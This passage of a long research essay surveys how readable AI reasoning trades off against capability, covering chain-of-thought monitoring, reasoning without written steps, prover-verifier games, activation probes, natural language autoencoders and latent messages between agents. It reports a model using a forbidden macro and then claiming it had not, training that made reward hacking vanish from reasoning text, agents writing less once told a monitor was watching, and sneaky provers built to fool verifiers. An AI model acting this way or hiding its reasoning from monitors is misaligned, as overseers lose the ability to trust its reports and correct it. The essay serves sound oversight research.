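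An overseer can learn something from such reasoning, because anyone who checks the proof can see the gap. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is more useful for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones. Finding no flaw is weaker evidence for an answer than a visible flaw is against it, since the model may have left out the part that mattered.

Arcuschin and colleagues cite a 2024 argument by nostalgebraist that other ways of explaining a model have similar problems with faithfulness and provide less expressive explanations. *Would this change your answer?* offers some support for this, finding that tools for inspecting a small reasoning model's internals added nothing to what researchers could learn from the transcript alone.

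### When a model has to write its steps down

Tests with planted hints mostly show how models behave when they don't need to write out their reasoning, because a model that reads "the answer is C" can choose C without any working. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this argument in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They distinguish reasoning that justifies an answer after the fact from reasoning the model uses to compute it, and they expect many severe harms to require the second kind.

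To test this, they repeated earlier experiments but made the undesirable behaviour harder to carry out. For example, a hint might give the answer only as the result of a long calculation. A model that cannot do the calculation internally has to write it out to use the hint, so a monitor can see what it is doing. The models exposed their reasoning in these harder tests. They could learn to obscure their intentions, but only with substantial help. The low scores on simple hints are therefore a poor guide to how much a monitor would see during a long and difficult plan.

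A simplified calculation shows what this argument depends on. Suppose a task needs *m* steps, each of which relies on the one before, and that a model can do at most *k* of them in a row without writing anything. It then has to write down intermediate results at least

*m*/*k* − 1

times, with *m*/*k* rounded up to a whole number. If a task has 100 steps and the model can do 10 at a time, it must write at least nine times. If it can do 50 at a time, once is enough, and if it can do 100, it need not write at all. The protection comes from the difference between the length of the task and the model's unaided ability. Korbak and colleagues rely on the same difference when they argue that dangerous plans would leave traces in text.

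OpenAI reported in December 2025 that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a 2026 forum post, describes a test in which Astra acted as the monitor on 263 cases designed to test sabotage detection. Astra caught 54% of the sabotage when it saw only actions and 99% when it also saw the reasoning, at a setting meant to raise false alarms in 1.5% of innocent cases. Reasoning can therefore be very useful evidence even when it is an incomplete record, as long as it includes the relevant part.

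### What models can do without written steps

The argument from necessity weakens as models learn to do more before they have to write. On 2 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published measurements of this ability. It had models answer mathematics problems without written working, and rated each problem by how long it would take a strong competition student. GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results. No model AISI had tested before had got beyond problems rated at about six minutes.

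As a rough illustration, treat a four-hour problem as a chain of equally difficult minutes. A model that can manage six minutes unaided would need 40 stretches and would have to write something down at least 39 times. A model that can manage 40 minutes would need six stretches and could write as few as five times. Real problems don't divide so evenly, and a student spends many of those minutes on things a model does instantly. But a longer unaided stretch still matters for tasks that remain far too long to do without writing, because the model can write things down less often.

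*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reaches a similar figure by another method and shows how uncertain such figures are. It uses 37 sets of problems, including mathematics, puzzles, science and programming, to estimate the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the sets, so there were too few hard problems to show the limit of its ability. The estimate, here for the 31 sets with short answers, depends heavily on how one handles this shortage.

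| Method | Task length at which Astra succeeds half the time |
|---|---|
| Real problem sets only | 2.5 hours |
| Ten imaginary sets of very long problems added, all assumed failures | 19 minutes |
| Sets that were too easy removed | 9 minutes |

The post's final estimate is eight minutes to an hour, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely. It notes that an earlier AISI estimate was 30 minutes. A commenter objected that much of the result depends on assuming that Astra would fail the imaginary problem sets completely. The reply was that Astra already fails many short puzzles, so it would be surprising if it could do 32-hour tasks without writing. The estimate also depends on the required success rate. With the imaginary sets included, Astra reaches 80% success only on tasks of about a minute and a half.

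Astra's ability to solve problems without written working is also very uneven. It answered all 1,000 questions that required a chain of up to ten lookups and solved 77% of a set of competition mathematics problems, but only 31% of sudoku puzzles and 15% of KenKen puzzles, which combine a number grid with arithmetic. A developer therefore can't identify a single level of difficulty above which every task requires written working.

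Readers of the post disagreed about the safety implications. One thought that even a few minutes of unwritten planning would be enough for a model to consider harmful actions, so Astra might already be impossible to monitor in the ways that matter. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes of unwritten planning is too little for ambitious long-term plans if AI companies are moderately competent, but found the trend extremely concerning. They disagreed mainly about whether harm would require a single long chain of reasoning. The necessity argument offers reassurance about plans that require one, but little about harmful acts that need only brief thought.

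OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, with "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths," according to the model card quoted by The Stack. Letting Astra write more therefore did not generally make up the difference. If better prediction of text reliably improves unwritten reasoning, as draganover argues, developers will not avoid this loss of monitorability merely by leaving the reasoning text alone.

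Models also write a good deal of reasoning they don't need, and this part can shrink while the necessary part stays the same. AISI asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figures on how often it happens in normal use. 凤凰网科技 also reports an OpenAI finding that agents wrote markedly less reasoning once they had been told that a monitor was watching. Some of the reasoning they left out was unnecessary if they could do the same work without it.

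AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the announcement, reports that many of the properties that make monitoring work are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

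A developer who reads "let's hack" in a model's reasoning may want to penalise the phrase, but the model can then improve its score either by no longer hacking or by hacking without writing that it is. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains evidence on which of these happens. Google analysed an existing small training run, not part of any production model, that had put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

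| Over the course of training | Change |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | 61% fewer |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | 26% more |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who judged the run by its reasoning text would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half. The solutions themselves suggest that it increased. Suppose the number of hacks rose in line with those features of the solutions, so that every 100 hacks at the start became 126 at the end. Then the unmentioned hacks rose from

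100 × 11.2% ≈ 11 to 126 × 36.4% ≈ 46,

about four times as many, while the hacks that the reasoning did mention fell only from 89 to 80. Training removed much of the vocabulary and left a larger share of the behaviour invisible to anyone reading the text.

Google also did a comparable run in which the model's thoughts were hidden from the scorer. Hacking-related language stayed roughly constant throughout training in that run, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the fall in the first run. The two runs provide only one small-scale comparison, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a large model.

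OpenAI has committed not to apply such pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models, a commitment that Korbak, Carroll and Baker repeated in March 2026. They warned that direct pressure could make reasoning harder to monitor even in models with little deliberate control over what they write. Scoring only the answer still puts some pressure on the reasoning, because one network writes both, and rewarding an answer also reinforces all the text that led to it. Training on outputs alone can therefore make reasoning less informative too.

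Developers can reduce these effects. One proposal is to let separate networks write the reasoning and the final answer, so that training the second does not directly change the first. Others train models to be more informative. Arcuschin and colleagues list several results of this kind:

- *Verbalization fine-tuning* teaches a model to mention the cues that influence it, and cut undetected unfaithfulness from 88% to 6%.
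- *Counterfactual simulation training* uses reversed questions much like the ones about the river and the salt flat. It raised the accuracy of monitors by 35 percentage points.
- Training a model to answer consistently despite one kind of bias also made it more consistent under eight kinds that the training had not included.

These methods also put pressure on what a model writes. A penalty on bad-looking thoughts rewards a model for leaving them out, while a test with reversed questions rewards reasoning that helps a reader predict the model's behaviour. A model can't pass this test just by choosing better words, but the test covers only the cases its designers thought to reverse.

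### Legibility by reward and legibility by design

Rewarding a system for readable steps can produce the same text as building it so that it must use those steps. With a reward, only the model's learned habits keep the text connected to the answer, and further training can change those habits. A structure can enforce the connection by computing the answer from the steps. *Lie to Me* describes a method called Faithful CoT, in which a language model translates a question into a computer program and a separate interpreter runs the program to get the answer. If the program adds 3 and 4, the answer is 7 even if the language model would have given a different one on its own, and changing the 4 to a 5 changes the answer to 8.

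The interpreter guarantees only that the answer follows from the program. It does not show why the language model translated the question into that program, just as the written-plan planner's list does not show why the pharmacy came first. Splitting a question into parts and answering them in separate contexts is a weaker version of the same approach. It also raised faithfulness in Radhakrishnan and colleagues' experiments, but with some loss of accuracy.

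Steps that a system is built to rely on can also carry information beyond their stated content. In the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the decision was designed to depend on the written summary, yet the summary's tone still conveyed the applicant's nationality. Free prose has much more room for such signals than a program or a list of stops drawn from a fixed set of addresses. But these restricted formats can also express fewer good plans, so the legibility tax is likely to be highest for them.

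If the van firm rewards its planner for clear explanations, it has to test after every round of training whether the explanations still match the routes. It doesn't need to repeat that test if the routing software receives only the written list, because the van will still follow the list even if further training makes the list worse or harder to interpret.

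## Whether solving and explaining can be separated

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so a developer might avoid the legibility tax by letting one model solve a problem in whatever way works best and training a second model to write a solution that people can check. This proposal came from an experiment in which a single model had to do both.

### The prover-verifier game

Kirchner and colleagues first trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct answers and not for readability. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions became largely unintelligible. Human judges had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They judged early solutions reliably but became slower and less accurate with later ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems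 that the model could not reliably solve, where checking is most useful.

As a remedy, the researchers adapted the *prover-verifier game* from Anil and colleagues (2021). A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be correct. Depending on its prompt, the prover tries to get the verifier to accept either a correct solution (the *helpful* role) or a wrong one (the *sneaky* role).

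Write π(*x*) for the helpful prover's solution to problem *x*, and *v*(*x*, *z*) for the verifier's score for a solution *z*, from 0 to 1. Let correct(*x*, *z*) be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The ideal result of the game satisfies two conditions:

- **Completeness:** for every problem *x*, correct(*x*, π(*x*)) = *v*(*x*, π(*x*)) = 1.
- **Soundness:** for every problem *x* and every prover π′ of the same kind, if correct(*x*, π′(*x*)) = 0, then *v*(*x*, π′(*x*)) = 0.

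Kirchner and colleagues prove that both conditions hold exactly when the game is in an equilibrium where the verifier commits to a strategy first and the provers respond as well as they can. The proof assumes that a prover can be any rule for turning problems into solutions, so real networks only approximate this result.

Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The researchers train a fresh verifier to rank correct solutions above wrong ones.
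2. They train a fresh prover against that verifier, in both roles, by reinforcement learning.
3. They add the prover's solutions, including the deceptive ones, to the next verifier's training examples.

The prover's reward depends on *V*′, the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for the prover's other attempts at the same problem. If *V*′ is positive, the reward is *V*′ if the answer fits the prover's role and −*V*′ if it doesn't. If *V*′ is zero or negative, the reward is −1. For example, a sneaky prover gets a reward of 2 for a wrong solution that scores 2 above average, and −2 for a correct solution with the same score.

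The deceptions became subtler over the rounds. An early problem was to find how many of Alex's 120 glasses of lemonade were left after a sale. The solution contained speculation about why Alex was selling lemonade, but no calculation of the number left. In a later problem, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, with paint at $50 a gallon and each gallon covering 400 square feet. They need 1,150 / 400 = 2.875 gallons, which rounds up to 3, so each pays $75. The sneaky solution gave the quotient as 3.25, which rounds up to 4, and used otherwise correct arithmetic to get $100 each.

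As the verifiers saw more of these attacks, new attackers needed more training to fool them. The helpful prover's accuracy rose from round to round, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's and were correct much more often. But it remained less accurate than the model trained on answers alone. Kim and Lee put the two models' accuracy at about 60% and 80%, a legibility tax of 20 points.

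The evidence about human readers is fairly strong for the helpful prover, with about 16,000 judgements from 75 people and equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. It is weak for the sneaky prover, which matters because soundness is about resisting deception. People became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds, but that pilot had only ten participants, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

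The method also depends on the verifier's size. It worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers that wrote badly. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover was accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause of these failures, but they suspect that a very small verifier can't follow any proof, while a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier its own size. They were surprised that solutions written for a small model were also easier for people to read, and this may not hold for harder subjects.

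Their training needed problems with known answers, which most of the tasks in Ought's proposals lack. It also needed a subject in which words can justify a conclusion. Face recognition doesn't meet this requirement, because people easily recognise a face but find it hard to explain how they know whose it is.

### A solver followed by a translator

Kirchner and colleagues thought their experiment might overstate the legibility tax. The prover had to use the same text to solve the problem and to justify its answer, so making the justification readable restricted how it could reason. They suggested training a second model to turn the first model's reasoning into a clear justification, which would also avoid putting pressure on the chain of thought.

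Kim and Lee built such a system, which they call a *decoupled prover-verifier game*. They trained a solver only to get answers right and then froze it. A *translator* receives the problem and the solver's solution and rewrites the solution, which should still end in the same answer. A sneaky translator tries to write a convincing proof of a wrong answer. The researchers give it the correct answer so that it can avoid that answer without solving the problem. The verifier learns to tell correct proofs from wrong ones, as before.

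The solver and translators started from Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 Meta model with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier started from a model with 1.5 billion.

| System | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to solve and prove | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation lowered the score by only 0.1 points, or about one problem in the test. Training one model to do both jobs lowered the score by 34.7 points.

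The second figure is probably too high, because the solver could reason at length before the translator wrote anything, while the joint model had to begin its proof immediately. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may have been another main cause of the joint model's low score. A fairer baseline would let the joint model reason privately first. The decoupled system also uses more computing, since a second model of the same size must read and rewrite the solution. If the translation is about as long as the original, the system generates roughly twice as much text.

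It is also unclear how much legibility improved in return for the 0.1 points lost, because Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people. They observed that the text generally became shorter and more structured. This may help a reader, but Roytburg and colleagues' results on brevity suggest that it does not necessarily help.

They also use "faithful" more narrowly than usual, to mean that a translation's final answer matches the solver's. If the solver adds the wrong two numbers, then makes a second mistake that cancels the first, the translator could write a flawless derivation of the same answer and count as perfectly faithful. A reader would correctly accept the answer but would not learn that the solver's method was unreliable.

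When the solver is wrong, as it would be on about 43% of the test problems, the translator has to argue for a wrong answer, just as the sneaky one does. The system is safe to rely on only if the reader can see the flaw in those translations, so a test with people would matter more than the accuracy figures.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

A translator can easily explain a solution that uses only ideas its reader already knows. If the solution depends on an idea that people don't have, someone has to teach them the idea first. Chess is one way to test whether such teaching is possible. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in its internal activations, although it had not been trained on human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues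 (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people lacked.

For a given position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. Write *z*⁺ₜ for the network's internal numbers after *t* moves of the preferred line and *z*⁻ₜ for those after *t* moves of an inferior one. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a list of weights *v*, which they found by solving

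minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every *t*.

The constraint requires the concept to be at least as present throughout the preferred line as in the inferior one. Minimising ‖*v*‖₁, the sum of the weights' absolute values, sets most of them to zero, which keeps the concept simple. For a plan meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

The researchers then showed examples of each candidate concept to another AI agent and kept the concept only if the agent became better at similar positions. They also required each concept to use information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones.

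In one example, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's exposed king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

In the study, four of the world's top grandmasters first tried to solve positions unaided, then studied positions with AlphaZero's moves shown, and finally tried new positions that used the same concepts. They tended to choose AlphaZero's moves more often after the teaching than before, and their comments suggested that they understood its plans. The published paper says only that the results "suggest an improvement", which is appropriate for a study of four players. Because the study compared players with their own earlier performance, practice with this type of puzzle could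 account for part of the gain.

The players learned from examples, not written explanations. Schut and colleagues found the concepts difficult to name without oversimplifying them, and could describe the one behind the queen's retreat only roughly, as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. People may therefore be able to learn a system's unfamiliar steps even when no one can put them precisely into words. But these players were among the best in the world, and the first filter had removed concepts that another agent could not learn, so the study doesn't indicate how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire.

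Some of what strong systems compute may be hard to express in human concepts. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength, accuracy fell to 50–65%. An explanation that uses only human concepts could therefore miss much of what determines the move.

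### Probes on latent reasoning

When a model reasons in its hidden states, an overseer could try to read those states directly. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested how well this replaces a written chain of thought. They compared four versions of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. One answered immediately, one wrote out its steps, and two, CODI and SIM-CoT, reasoned in hidden states called continuous thoughts. CODI trains the model's internal state just before the answer to match its state after written reasoning. SIM-CoT adds a decoder that must reconstruct each written step from the corresponding thought.

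The monitors had to determine whether a hint had changed a model's answer. The hint was always the correct answer, so a monitor could not detect its influence just by checking for mistakes. Some models hardly responded to hints, so the researchers trained all the models to respond to them.

Monitors that read text did well in mathematics when the model wrote out its steps. The stated answer contradicted the last step of the calculation in 79% of the cases where the hint changed the answer, compared with 4% of other cases. On common-sense questions, where plausible reasons can support several answers, a similar mismatch appeared in only 26% of hint-driven cases and 7% of others. A monitor's score is the probability that it rates a random hint-driven case as more suspicious than a random other one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. When the researchers replaced the reasoning in the hint-driven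 cases with reasoning from unrelated questions, the score rose from 0.68 to 0.82, which suggests that the monitor depended heavily on such mismatches.

For the latent models, the researchers turned the continuous thoughts back into text with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's ordinary output layer to its hidden states. On mathematics problems, this text often included numbers from the intended calculation, and monitors given the text did about as well as monitors given written reasoning. On common-sense questions, the logit lens produced mostly unreadable fragments. SIM-CoT's decoder did no better, producing almost the same phrase about "people" for every thought.

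A probe on the hidden states behind the answer was the best monitor in most cases. Its scores were as follows:

| Probe's score | Mathematics, familiar data | Mathematics, new data | Common sense, familiar data | Common sense, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written steps | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

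In mathematics, hiding the reasoning made little difference to the probe's performance. On a new set of common-sense questions, both latent models were much harder to monitor, and the probe for SIM-CoT was barely better than chance. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was written out.

This could help developers detect a behaviour they already know about, but it does not make probes a general replacement for readable steps. The researchers could label their training examples because they had run each question with and without the hint. A developer has no such labels for a form of cheating that nobody has thought of. The probe also concentrated on the answer, so it could show that the hint had mattered but not how the model had used it. Ferreira and colleagues add that earlier researchers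 have found ways to hide information from probes, and they did not test whether their own probe would still work after training that rewarded evading it.

The same experiment gives another measure of the legibility tax. Without hints, written steps scored 61.9% in mathematics, about six points more than either latent method. On common-sense questions they scored 62.9%, which was 1.5 to 3.5 points less than the latent methods and 5.4 points less than answering immediately.

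### Turning internal states into sentences

A probe answers one question that someone chose in advance. A *natural language autoencoder* produces an open-ended description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the version that Anthropic built. One language model, the verbaliser, turns a hidden state into a short text. Another, the reconstructor, tries to recover the state from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for a high value of

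1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the hidden states).

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average state, and 1 is perfect. Anthropic's pairs of models scored 0.6 to 0.8. The formula doesn't require readable English, but the researchers first trained both models on ordinary summaries, and the text stayed readable. Paraphrasing the text or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly, so the two models were probably not relying on a hidden code.

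The descriptions have revealed things that a model did not write. During training, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a program. It used one anyway and added a line saying it had not. Descriptions of its hidden states mentioned misleading a grader, but its visible text did not. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions had mentioned Russian well before the reply began, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

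But the descriptions also contain false statements, sometimes naming a source or quoting a sentence that does not appear in the text the model was processing. The rate of these errors stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise people to look for themes and for claims that recur at several points, and to confirm them by other methods.

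In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that the training objective allows this problem because a sentence can identify a hidden state without describing it correctly. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "worried about the bridge" whenever a van planner's state represented the pharmacy's deadline. The reconstructor could learn the association and recover the state perfectly, but the dispatcher would get the wrong explanation.

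Later work has reduced some of these errors. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained the verbaliser to describe the range of states that fit its text instead of a single state. This curbed the growth of false claims and poor writing in three families of open models while keeping the gains in usefulness. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also reduced false claims and improved results on tests such as detecting a misleading hint or a silent fabrication. But they found that long training could make some of these results worse, so a developer can't just train until the reconstruction score stops rising. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes changing the model itself so that its states are easier to decode. This brings back a legibility tax,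 which the paper measures as the increase in the model's text-prediction errors.

### What an overseer can use a translation for

Like a certificate, a translated solution is enough when the overseer only needs to know whether an answer is right, if the reader can catch a false proof. It is much less useful for correcting the system because, as with the explaining planner, editing the text does not change the route. Editing a description of a hidden state, however, can have some effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" and related words with "mouse" and its related words in a description of Claude's plan for a rhyme, then used the reconstructor to alter the model's state to match. The rhyme changed about half the time. This is evidence that the description captured part of the plan, but such edits are too unreliable for controlling a system.

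A translator that only has to preserve the answer is least useful for investigating the solver's motives, because it isn't rewarded for reporting that the solver favoured one customer or noticed a test. To investigate motives, the firm would do better to keep the solver's own working and leave it ungraded. A separate translator makes this easier because the working no longer has to suit a reader. If the solver produces no written working, a probe can flag a kind of favouritism the firm already suspects, and a verbaliser can suggest other kinds to investigate. Before acting on either, the firm could change the customer's name in otherwise identical orders and see whether the route changes.

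## How the trade-off appears in language-model agents

A language-model agent uses tools to run commands, edit files and search the web over many steps, often with help from other agents. Its task decomposition therefore includes the plan, the instructions to each helper, the messages between helpers and whatever the system stores for later, as well as the chain of thought. A designer can require each of these to be text or let training determine its form.

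### One software task, two designs

Suppose the van firm wants customers to book two-hour delivery slots on its website. Someone has to find where the code stores delivery times, add slots to the database, change the booking page, make the route planner schedule deliveries within the slots, and test the result.

A *written-plan agent* lists those five subtasks. A fixed program then gives each one to a *subagent*, a separate run of a language model with its own instructions, which ends by writing a short handover. An engineer can strike out a bad subtask before any code changes. But the program goes through all five subtasks in order even when the job only needs a one-line fix, and a handover can leave out something important. For example, the database might store times in universal time, which is an hour behind British summer time. If the database subagent doesn't mention this, the planner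 subagent may assume local time, and the vans will arrive an hour early all summer. An engineer who looks into the complaints can find the omission in the handover.

An *end-to-end agent* learns from a single reward for whether the finished website passes its tests. Training determines when it plans, how many subagents it creates and what it remembers. Its subagents might also pass each other internal states instead of text. The database subagent's state may include the time zone along with everything else it read, so this design might avoid the mistake that makes the vans arrive early. If they still arrive early, the engineer can read the code but not the message that misled the planner subagent.

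| Part of the job | Written-plan agent | End-to-end agent with internal messages |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the work | A list, before work starts | Visible only as subagents start work |
| Handovers | Readable, but may omit details | Fuller, but unreadable |
| Memory | Written notes | Stored numbers |
| Commands, code and test results | Readable | Readable |

The end-to-end agent learns how to divide the work through training and passes messages as internal states. A developer can make these two design choices separately, and most systems that learn to divide their own work still give instructions in words.

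### Fixed workflows and learned orchestration

The *orchestrator* divides the work, as the upper policy does in hierarchical reinforcement learning. In a static workflow, designers fix the set of subagents before the run. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an *agent swarm* as a system whose orchestrator creates subagents during the run, gives them different roles and tools, and runs them in parallel.

Running subagents in parallel saves time only if the subtasks don't depend on each other. If each of the website's five subtasks takes ten minutes, doing them in order takes 50 minutes. Doing the middle three in parallel takes 30, and adding more subagents would not shorten that unless the work were divided more finely. When they run in parallel, the planner subagent also starts before the database subagent has written its handover, so both need the time zone information from the start.

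Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is the best-documented large system of this kind. According to Kimi's announcement, it can direct up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls, with no predefined subagents or workflow. The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) compares the swarm of subagents with a single agent on searches that must gather many items. The swarm was up to 4.5 times as fast and had an F1 score of 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for the single agent. F1 falls if a system misses items or includes wrong ones.

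Because the baseline was a single agent, these figures combine the benefit of having many workers with the benefit of learning how to direct them. A fixed workflow with the same number of subagents might have achieved much of the gain. The comparison therefore does not measure how much performance a designer would lose by writing the plan in advance.

Moonshot did not leave the decomposition entirely to the final result. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, gives the orchestrator's reward as

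*r*(performance) + *λ*₁*r*(parallel) + *λ*₂*r*(finish),

where the second term rewards parallel work and the third rewards finishing subtasks. Moonshot changed the weights *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ over the course of training. The need for extra terms recalls the option-critic experiments, in which a reward for the task alone tended to make separate steps disappear. Moonshot also kept the subagents fixed while it trained the orchestrator, partly because it is hard to tell which of many agents deserves credit for a result when all of them are changing. The survey notes that the full details of the algorithm are not public.

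Learned orchestration can leave a readable record. In *AOrchestra* (2026), every delegation explicitly specifies an instruction, the context to pass on, the tools and the model to use. An engineer could see from this record, for example, that a planner subagent never received the database files. *E³-Orch* (2026) trains an orchestrator that writes milestones and a plan of which subtasks depend on which. Its reward covers performance, cost and whether the plans are well formed and executable. It doesn't cover how easily a person can follow the plans, so they could become terse or odd and still score well.

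Text handovers can reduce accuracy. *DynaFlow* (2026) evaluated a partly trained orchestrator and found that failures to pass on information, together with the orchestrator's own wrong judgements, could lead a workflow to a wrong answer. In response, the researchers chose better examples for the next stage of training and kept the same kind of workflow.

### Messages without text

Internal messages are usually *KV caches*. As a transformer reads, it stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each token at each layer, and uses them to process later tokens. Passing this cache to another agent saves the sender from writing a message and the receiver from processing one. *Beyond tokens* (2026), which surveys 18 methods, including nine that pass KV caches, reports that the saving grows with the length of the material.

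Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a system called LatentMAS on this principle. In one version a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in sequence. Each agent reasons by feeding its hidden state back into itself, as Coconut does, then passes its cache on. Only the solver writes text. The method needs no training. On two sets of short programming problems, the largest model they tested did as follows:

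| Qwen3-14B | One agent | Four agents, text messages | Four agents, internal messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ accuracy | 76.8% | 81.1% | 86.5% |
| HumanEval+ time per run | 1,084 s | 4,062 s | 1,285 s |
| MBPP+ accuracy | 68.5% | 72.8% | 75.7% |
| MBPP+ time per run | 2,410 s | 8,728 s | 2,400 s |

Internal messages save time much more consistently than they improve accuracy. With an 8-billion-parameter model, text and internal messages tied on HumanEval+ at 80.5%. Across all the tests, internal messages raised accuracy over text by an average of 2.8% when the agents worked in sequence and 4.6% when several specialists reported to a summariser, and made the systems about four times as fast. The paper's headline gain of up to 14.6% is relative to a single agent, and much of that gain therefore comes from using several agents.

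Later papers report larger gains on particular tasks. In *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026), the receiving agent describes what it needs and is sent only the relevant part of the cache. With a Qwen 3 model on FanOutQA, whose questions draw on many documents, this method transferred 75% less state, and was 14.7 percentage points more accurate than text messages and 3.2 times as fast. The method in *Think Before You Speak* (2026) blends caches from different models and shortens the wait for the first word of a reply by a factor of up to 12.2. *Beyond tokens* reports delays between 2 and 24 times shorter across several papers, but warns that their baselines and hardware differ and that researchers may be more likely to publish favourable results.

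It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the messages themselves. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) tested LatentMAS by giving the receiver the cache from a different question. On standard mathematics, science and medical questions, the wrong cache did about as well as the right one. With Qwen3 models, the difference was within 2.8 points, the size of the gain LatentMAS had reported. In one medical test, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but replacing it with another question's cache lowered accuracy by only 0.4. A well-formed cache evidently helped the model even when it came from a different question.

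The result was very different when the receiver needed information that only the sender had. Cheng and colleagues invented pairings of nonsense words, showed them only to the sender and asked the receiver about them. An 8-billion-parameter model answered every question correctly with the right cache. With a cache from a sender that had seen only irrelevant pairings, it scored 23–25%, about chance with four options. When it received the cache from another question, about 64% of its answers matched what that cache implied.

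For the van firm, then, an internal message matters most in cases like the time zone, where one subagent knows something that another does not. A wrong message can also mislead the receiver without leaving any text to check. The medical and mathematical results suggest that some of the apparent advantage over text might remain without useful messages, but Cheng and colleagues did not test programming, where LatentMAS made several of its larger gains.

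Zou and colleagues added a "debug mode" that translates agents' hidden states into text. An engineer could use it to look for a fault, but the text is open to the same doubts as other such translations.

A similar trade-off can arise with an agent's memory. The software developer Simon Willison notes that OpenAI's Astra scored 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, at a cost of $19,000, with software that kept its "opaque reasoning state" between requests. With the benchmark's default software, it scored 62.7% and cost $26,000. The first setup also compressed long conversations, so memory may not explain the whole difference. The state may be ordinary text that OpenAI can read but its customers can't. If so, hiding it is a commercial decision, and the model's performance doesn't depend on it being hidden.

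### More steps than anyone can read

Even if every message is in plain English, there may be far too many messages. Moonshot's next version, K2.6, can coordinate 300 subagents over 4,000 steps. At 30 seconds per step, one person would need

4,000 × 30 seconds ≈ 33 hours

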